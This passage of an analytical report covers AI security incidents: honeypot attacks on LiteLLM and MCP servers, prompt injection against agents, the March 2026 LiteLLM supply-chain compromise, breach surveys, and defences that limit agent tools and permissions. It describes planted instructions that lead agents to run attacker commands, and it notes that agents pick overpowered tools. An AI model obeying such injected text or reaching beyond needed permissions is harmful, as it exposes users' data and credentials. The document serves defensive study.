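*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make these choices explicit. The analyst first writes a question with a subject (S), an opportunity for harm (O), a risk event (R) and a timeframe (T), in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For the example, the question could be "Among firms that connect an AI assistant to incoming email, how many lose data through it per year?"

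The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available.

| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | A regulator or platform publishes the data |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Surveys, usage figures and incident databases each cover part of the question |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
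| 4 | Abstain | The experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The answer is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. If both trends are clear enough, the question falls into one of four trajectories. Otherwise, it is "Unclassifiable".

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

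The invented example is labelled Mitigating even though thefts tripled. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a trajectory does not show the absolute scale of harm, so a problem labelled Mitigating can still be large and growing.

Their method also accounts for uncertainty in the estimates when it assigns a label. For a case study on chatbots and self-harm, they assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. With the same assumptions, the 40% fall in the example has a 95% interval from an 81% fall to an 87% rise, so even the direction of the change is uncertain. Their formula would give the example a weight of about 51% for Mitigating, 38% for Unclassifiable and 11% for Escalating.

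Autonomous vehicles are much easier to assess, because US operators must report certain crashes to a federal regulator. The regulator recorded 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so incidents per mile fell by about 42%. They give "Mitigating" a weight of 91%.

### How well do news reports track harm?

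Mandatory crash reports can also be used to test incident databases that rely on the news. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues divide the life of an AI hazard into six phases, much as epidemiologists divide an outbreak. They inferred the phases for autonomous vehicles from the AI Incident Database, which consists mainly of news articles, and compared them with phases based on reports that companies must file in California.

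The two sets of phases barely matched. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would predict. But experts who read the same news-based data found turning points that the statistics had missed, so the database contains useful information that automated counting loses.

In the self-harm case study, for example, the number of matching entries in the OECD's news-based incident monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit or follow-up story can appear as a new incident.

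News counts probably track attacks on AI products even less well, because a crash on a public road has witnesses, while a company may never notice that someone has copied its files, or may not disclose it. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

### Why the financial firms stayed unclassified

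Mengesha and colleagues also tried their method on deliberate attacks. They asked how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffered a data breach after an attacker used AI against them, comparing the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. The question covers attacks that used AI, whether or not they targeted an AI product, but anyone counting attacks on AI products would face the same obstacles.

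The best source on harm was Verizon's annual collection of breach investigations. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while those in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In both years, about 70% of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, so the true number at large firms could have risen or fallen. The mix of organisations that give Verizon data also changes every year. No source recorded how far AI was involved.

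Exposure was even harder to measure, because the right denominator is the number of attacks on these firms, including those that failed or that nobody noticed. Among the incidents Verizon recorded at large financial firms, 87% in the first year and 96% in the second were confirmed breaches. Attackers probably don't succeed that often. More likely, firms deal with failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators only after a breach.

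The researchers could estimate that between 1,500 and 2,500 financial firms are this large, but they couldn't tell from that number how often the firms are attacked. They suspected that attacks were increasing but declined to classify the trend. That was the right decision, because an estimate of harm per attack would have depended on two guesses.

### What attackers do to decoy servers

Researchers can observe attacks directly by putting decoy servers on the internet. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so almost any activity on one comes from an attacker or a scanner. The security company Wiz ran decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Ollama, Langflow and other AI software, and described 90 days of results in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*.

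Attackers used two flaws in the way LiteLLM handles MCP. In the first, the gateway gave full MCP access to anyone whose token failed the check, so the token "x" was enough. The second was in a feature that tests a new MCP server by running its start command. Attackers submitted a fake server whose command downloaded a cryptocurrency miner and then sent a valid MCP greeting, so the test appeared to succeed.

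Some attackers clearly knew the software well. They read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, where an ordinary password stealer wouldn't look, and asked the gateway which model it was connected to. On another decoy, an attacker hid a mining program in a folder named after Claude Code's settings folder.

Wiz also reports prompt injection against decoys running LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED. The attackers apparently told an agent to run a command that would contact an address they controlled, confirming that the agent had obeyed. This evidence is less direct because Wiz saw the resulting commands but didn't capture the prompts, so the prompt it published is a reconstruction.

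Wiz gives no totals for decoys or attacks. Other companies do give counts of attacks:

- Pillar Security's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day, according to Techzine.
- Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts, including use of a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure.
- GreyNoise saw no attacks specific to MCP on its MCP decoys, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), a blog post from November 2025.

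The change from none to thousands may not reflect a sharp rise in attacks, because Pillar's sessions include attacks on model servers as well as on MCP, and each company used its own decoys and its own definition of an attack. The totals also depend on how many decoys each company ran. Pillar's total would be 700 sessions per decoy if it had 50 decoys, but only 35 if it had 1,000.

Decoys could supply the denominator for an attack rate, because their operators know exactly how many there are and how long each was online. A company could test the effect of integrations by running decoys that are identical except that half show one connected tool and half show ten. GreyNoise did something similar with logins, using one decoy that needed no key, one that required a key, and one with a key that GreyNoise had deliberately exposed.

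A decoy imitates a server that somebody has left open, so attacks on it are weak evidence about an assistant hosted by its vendor. Microsoft (2026) describes recent investigations of activity against three real deployments: a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow system for searching documents and a Kestra system for running automated workflows. These cases confirm that such attacks happen outside research, but they are not enough to calculate a rate.

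### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Attackers have also tampered with LiteLLM itself. It connects applications to more than 100 models, according to Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd*, and developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack on LiteLLM to a campaign that began on 19 March, when attackers compromised the vulnerability scanner Trivy. LiteLLM ran Trivy every time it built a release. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who lead the company behind LiteLLM, name three weaknesses that let the attack spread. The build system didn't pin Trivy to a known version, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so the tampered scanner could read them.

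On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, on PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. Both searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent what they found to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Customers who used the company's hosted service or its official Docker image were safe. But developers who never installed LiteLLM directly could still have received the malicious code through an agent framework or an MCP server that depends on it.

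Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites an analysis of PyPI's public data that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. None of these accounts explains the difference. A firm checking its own systems should assume the longer period, and LiteLLM sensibly tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00 UTC.

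Download counts can overstate the number of victims, since an automated build may install the same package hundreds of times a day. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) write in *Governing at Machine Speed* that the attackers took credentials from thousands of organisations, but neither PyPI nor LiteLLM gives a number of victims.

LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that on 21 October its own release system built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0, despite the extra protection the company had added after the March incident.

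The case is good evidence that a popular AI component can expose a very large number of systems in a few hours. It is weaker evidence that attackers chose LiteLLM because of AI, since the March campaign also hit ordinary developer tools and telnyx, a communications package, and spread wherever stolen credentials gave access. AI did make LiteLLM a more valuable target, because a LiteLLM gateway can hold keys for every model provider a firm uses.

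### What IBM asked, and whom

The most direct figures on breaches of AI models or applications come from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report. In the 2025 edition, the first to study the subject, 13% of organisations reported such breaches (IBM, 2025). The share was "more than 20%" in the 2026 edition (IBM, 2026), and Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi give the exact figure as 21%.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi describe the 21% as a share of all breaches, but IBM's announcement gives it as a share of organisations. The 2026 report covers 602 organisations that had all suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so they aren't a sample of businesses in general. About 126 of them reported a breach aimed at AI. If one firm in ten had a data breach of any kind that year, and IBM's sample were typical of those firms, about 2% of all firms would have had a breach aimed at AI.

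The rise from 13% to 21% is also less certain than it looks. In 2025, a further 8% of organisations didn't know whether they had suffered such a breach, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*. If all of them had, the 2025 figure would have been 21%. IBM also changed its description slightly, from "breaches of AI models or applications" to "a breach targeting AI models or applications", so the two surveys may not have asked quite the same question.

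Growing use of AI could explain the whole rise in reported breaches. If half of the organisations in the first survey ran AI applications and 81% of those in the second did, about 26% of AI users would have reported a breach in each year. We would expect a constant rate like this if new deployments carried the same risk as old ones.

The reported causes are more informative about integrations. Compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins accounted for 27% of the AI breaches, and badly configured cloud systems for another 27%. These were the two most common causes, which fits the view that attackers usually get in through the systems around a model. But IBM's first category puts plug-ins together with ordinary applications, so the share due to integrations alone could be much lower. (IBM's headline that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled" refers to attackers who used AI, mostly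 for deepfakes and malware.)

### Vulnerability counts also measure effort

Counts of published software flaws are a tempting substitute for counts of attacks, but they also depend on how hard people look.

A product may have many published flaws simply because many people have examined it. For example, a program with 100 hidden flaws might have 5 in the public record after one person examines it and 40 after an AI system does, but it is equally vulnerable in both cases.

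As far as anyone knows, attackers exploit only a small minority of published flaws. If people searched harder for flaws and attackers did nothing new, that share would fall as more flaws were published. If the share held steady while the number of published flaws doubled, the number of exploited flaws would double too, but that increase could have several causes. Publication itself may help attackers, as it seems to have done with the LiteLLM flaw that they were using within five days. Defenders might also have become better at noticing exploitation. And a count that covers all software can't show whether AI products with more integrations have more exploited flaws.

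### How far the evidence supports a link

The strongest argument that more deployments and integrations bring more attacks is that some attacks require an integration. EchoLeak needed Copilot's access to a mailbox, and the Salesloft Drift theft needed tokens that customers had issued to connect a chat agent. Attackers also now write tools that target LiteLLM's internals, which would hardly be worth the effort if few firms used LiteLLM. Together, these points make it very likely that wider deployment has increased the total number of attacks on AI products.

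There are also strong reasons not to conclude more than this from present data. No published study compares firms that have many integrations with otherwise similar firms that have few. Decoys measure attacks on servers left open on purpose, and IBM questioned only firms that had already suffered a breach. Some attacks through AI products may have replaced other attacks, since a thief who steals Salesforce records through an AI vendor might otherwise have stolen them through another supplier. Even a steady breach rate would be weak evidence that deployment brings no more attacks, because in Choi's model firms that expand their defence along with their deployment suffer breaches no more often.

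The available figures are too limited to show whether harm per exposure is rising or falling. IBM's figure for the share of organisations with an AI breach grew by a factor of 1.6. Menlo Ventures' estimates offer two possible measures of exposure over a similar, though not identical, period: the share of enterprises paying for AI, which grew by a factor of 1.2, and their spending on it, which grew by a factor of 5.4. By a rough calculation, harm per exposure rose by 37% if exposure is measured by the share of enterprises paying, which makes the trajectory Escalating, but fell by 70% if it is measured by spending, which makes the trajectory Mitigating. Neither measure counts integrations, so for now the framework's classification has to be Unclassifiable.

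## How much of the attack surface can be removed, and at what cost?

A firm can remove access that nobody uses without knowing how often attacks occur. Protective measures can reduce the number of entry points, what an attacker can reach through them, or how easily an attempt succeeds. Nearly all of them inconvenience users, for example by making a task fail or requiring an extra click.

### Least privilege

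Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the authority it needs for its current task. An AI product that followed this principle would get access to tools and data when a task starts and lose that access when the task ends. If a customer asks where a parcel is, an online shop's assistant needs that customer's order and the courier's tracking page. It doesn't need the email tool or anyone else's records. Strangers can still write to the assistant, so the number of entry points stays the same, but a hostile message can reach far fewer tools and much less data.

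Companies usually set permissions by job role rather than by task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) attributes this to the work of changing a person's permissions for every task. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so a program can read each one and set the agent's permissions to match.

Telling the model to restrain itself is a poor substitute for having the application refuse to run a tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, a June 2026 study, found that agents often choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and do so more after a temporary failure. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little after such failures. Extra training helped substantially, but it doesn't rule out misuse of a tool as blocking it does.

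### Hiding tools until the task needs them

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) tests a program that decides which tools an agent can see at each step. The test used 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files, each rated low, medium or high risk. Reading a file is low risk, while sending an email or transferring money is high risk. The main measure is the number of medium- and high-risk tools visible per step.

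The program knows what each tool requires and produces, so it can work out a route to the user's goal. It chooses the route with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A medium-risk tool adds 1 to the total risk and a high-risk tool adds 4. The program then hides any risky tool on the route until the agent obtains authorisation for it, such as a confirmed recipient.

The test had 182 tasks. In 80 of them, a risky tool looked useful before the agent was allowed to use it. Iyer and Babu attacked each of those 80 tasks with three wordings of a planted instruction. The agent was a simple program that followed every planted instruction if the necessary tool was visible to it.

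| Tools the agent can see | Risky tools visible per step | Needed tool visible when needed | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 82% | 100% |
| Those that could run at this point | 1.51 | 100% | 75% |
| Only the next on the shortest route | 0.20 | 88% | 25% |
| Only the next on the lowest-scoring route, once authorised (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 94% | 0% |

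Every method in the table completed every task, so hiding a needed tool at some steps didn't prevent success. But when Iyer and Babu set λ to 0.5, the program selected short, risky routes and then hid the tools on them. As a result, 20 tasks failed, which was half of all the tasks that needed an authorised action.

The keyword method removed 90% of the visible risky tools but stopped no attacks, because the tool the attacker wanted was still there. Requiring authorisation reduced the average count only from 0.20 to 0.18, but it stopped the remaining attacks.

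Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, the risk ratings and the attacks themselves. They repeated the comparison with seven language models, and for each model exactly 25% of the attacks succeeded without the authorisation check and none succeeded with it. The 25% is the share of tasks with a risky shortcut. Where the platform allowed it, the test also forced the models to pick a tool at every step, so the result is weak evidence of how well they resist attacks.

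The authorisations are also broad. Reading an email counts as approval to delete it, whereas a real product would probably have to ask the user. When the planted text could forge an authorisation, 25% of attacks worked again. The method also doesn't check how the agent uses an authorised tool, so a planted instruction could still change the address on a permitted email.

In other tests, restricting tools reduced task completion much more. Du and colleagues compared their own defence with several others, including Tool Filter, which limits the tools available to an agent. On the DTap tests, Tool Filter reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 11.2%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack fell from 80.7% to 29.0%. On AgentDyn, which has open-ended tasks that require the agent to change its plan, Tool Filter stopped every attack, but the agent completed no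 tasks.

Limiting how an agent uses a tool may reduce task completion less than hiding the tool. The defence by Du and colleagues derives limits from the user's request, such as the one address an email may go to. In DTap's telecom tests, such limits on single actions cut the attack success rate from 42.3% to 17.2%. Adding limits on totals, a list of permitted tools and thresholds for unusual activity cut it to 6.4%. With all the limits on, task completion without attacks fell only from 75.5% to 72.7%.

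### Granting permissions for each task

Noyan studied the same trade-off with permissions instead of visible tools, using 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task is labelled with the permissions it needs. Of the 15 permissions, four are high-risk and count 3 points each, eight count 2 and three count 1, so an agent with all of them scores 4×3 + 8×2 + 3×1 = 31.

Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks to predict which permissions each task needs, and tested it on the other 100. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, did the same job after seeing six examples. Both models give a confidence level for each permission, and the owner sets the minimum level at which the system grants it.

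| Model and setting | Unneeded points granted per task | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, strictest | 0.42 | 27% |
| RoBERTa, recommended | 0.53 | 21% |
| RoBERTa, loosest | 0.97 | 16% |
| Haiku, strictest | 0.67 | 22% |
| Haiku, standard | 1.12 | 11% |
| Haiku, loosest | 2.88 | 10% |

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for use in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be denied a needed permission, and at least 90% of the permissions granted had to be necessary (a precision of at least 0.90). Every setting failed the first condition.

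Fixed permissions for each department removed 27.9% of the 31 points on average. Combining them with RoBERTa's recommended setting removed 84.4%, but left 23% of tasks without a permission they needed. If the system asked a person to approve each missing permission, an employee who gave the agent 20 tasks a day would be interrupted four or five times.

### Does removing 84% of the surface remove 84% of the risk?

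Noyan equates reducing the attack surface with reducing risk, writing that a mechanism which removes 85% of the weighted surface has "effectively closed 85% of the cyber security risk". The study doesn't support this, because all 600 tasks are legitimate and it never measured whether attacks became rarer or less harmful.

Like the simple tool score for the shop's assistant, the points don't account for combinations of permissions. Reading the company database and sending web requests count for 3 points each. An agent left with only these two permissions has lost 25 of its 31 points, or 81%, but it can still copy the database to an attacker's website. The percentage makes the agent look safe, although Meta's Rule of Two would flag it.

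Wrongly blocking a task also raises the percentage. Adding the department limits to RoBERTa raised it from 84.2% to 84.4%, entirely because two tasks lost a permission they needed. A system that granted no permissions would score 100%. Based on the published averages, a system that granted exactly the right permissions would score at most about 85%, so 84.4% is close to the best useful result.

The reduction also depends on the baseline, and few companies give every agent all 15 permissions. Compared with permissions set by department, the combined system removed 78.3% of the remaining points.

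Noyan's design also relies on an honest task description. That is reasonable when an employee writes it, but the shop's assistant gets its tasks from strangers. If a customer asks for an export of all orders, that task would need access to all orders. The shop therefore has to set a fixed limit on the assistant's access that no message can raise.

### Measures outside the single product

Customers also depend on the registries, servers and token systems around a product, where other measures apply.

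| Measure | What it lowers | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| The registry keeps every version of a server's tool definitions | Ease of attack, because others can spot a hostile change | Very little, though developers have to publish each change |
| The client pins a server's version and address | Ease of attack, because a changed server can't take over unnoticed | Automatic fixes and new features |
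| Access tokens expire quickly | Reach, because a stolen token soon stops working | Time spent signing in again, and some long tasks |
| A person approves outward actions | Ease of attack, because the attacker must also fool that person | Speed and staff time |
| The firm removes unused connectors | Entry points and reach | Time to reconnect when someone needs one again |

A client (the AI application that connects to a server) can pin the server's version, its address and a fingerprint of its tool definitions, and ask for the user's approval again if any of them changes. This would expose many of the silent changes found in the official MCP registry, although clients have no official copy of the definitions to compare against. The developer of a remote server can also change its code without changing the definitions, and clients cannot pin that code.

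Some experimental evidence supports protecting tool definitions. When Du and colleagues let attackers adapt to their defence, most of the successful attacks exploited tool descriptions. They then repeated the attacks, restoring the trusted descriptions before each run. The success rate fell from 12.0% to 1.2% for one automated attack method and from 15.7% to 1.2% for another, with little change in completed tasks.

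Pinning probably wouldn't interrupt users often. In Bharti's record of the registry, 3.3% of servers changed their description within 30 days. If tool definitions change about as often, a firm with 30 servers would review about one change a month. Missing security fixes is a bigger drawback. A firm that had pinned an older LiteLLM release would have avoided the malicious versions of March 2026, but would also have kept any flaws in the old release until someone updated it.

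Short-lived tokens offer less protection when data is stolen quickly. The attacker in the Salesloft Drift theft copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, so a one-hour token would have lasted long enough for the theft. Its expiry would have interrupted the days of exploration beforehand, unless the attacker also had a refresh token. Narrower permissions would have limited what the attacker could steal. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with low-risk permissions and requesting others when the user first needs them. The user sees more consent screens, but each is shorter, and according to the guide, people tend to decline long lists of permissions.

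Having a person approve every action is easy to set up but takes a lot of staff time. If the shop's assistant sends 200 emails a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, staff spend more than an hour a day checking them. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as refunds.

Removing unused connectors has the fewest drawbacks of the measures in the table. If the shop disconnects the ticket system, its source-to-action pairs fall from nine to four, and an assistant that wasn't using the system works as before. Some product features encourage broader access instead. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a directory of more than 950 servers and a way for administrators to connect one for a whole organisation, so that staff have access from their first login. Staff don't have to set up the connection themselves, but people who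 will never use the server also get access to it.

### The MCP specification of July 2026

The protocol itself could handle some of these duties. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a major revision of its specification on 28 July. Its announcement presents most of the changes as ways to make servers more reliable and easier to scale, but several also affect the attack surface.

The revision removes sessions. Previously, a server could give each client a session number, which the client repeated in later requests. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri explain in *The New MCP Specification* that an attacker who obtained the number could impersonate the user. Each request is now independent, so there is no session number to obtain. A server that needs to remember something between requests instead creates a handle, a piece of text that the model passes back as an input to a tool.

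The handle is part of the conversation, so a planted instruction might get the model to reveal it. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) calls a handle obtained this way a valid credential, but a thief can use it only if the server doesn't check each handle against the signed-in user. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that the specification doesn't prescribe a method for verifying handles, so each developer has to build one.

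The stricter login rules make attacks harder. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) forbids a client from reusing its credentials with a different login service. A client must also check the name of the service that answered, if the answer includes one. Login services are advised but not required to include the name, so the client may have nothing to check. The revision also discourages automatic client registration but lets existing systems continue to use it. That feature was behind the most common flaw that Zhou and colleagues found in servers with OAuth. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the login changes as refinements, since earlier versions already included OAuth 2.1.

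A server can now pause a tool call to request the user's confirmation without holding a connection open. The database company Supabase plans to use this before running a query that would delete data. Confirmation protects users from mistakes and from some planted instructions, but a hostile server would skip it, so the client still needs its own approval step.

Requests to remote servers must also carry the tool's name in a header, where a company's gateway can read it and block the tool. This can limit what an attacker can reach, provided the server checks that the header matches the request. Blocking by name can stop all emails, but it can't allow emails to customers while stopping those to an attacker. Developers can also copy a tool's inputs into headers, but then every system along the way may log any secrets they contain.

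The list of changes includes no requirement to keep old tool definitions or to pin a server. Servers must now indicate how long a client may reuse a list of tools, and clients can ask to be notified when the list changes. Neither measure checks whether the new definitions are safe, so client developers have to add that check. Features marked for removal will keep working for at least twelve months, and a client that supports both the old and new versions during that time has to defend both.
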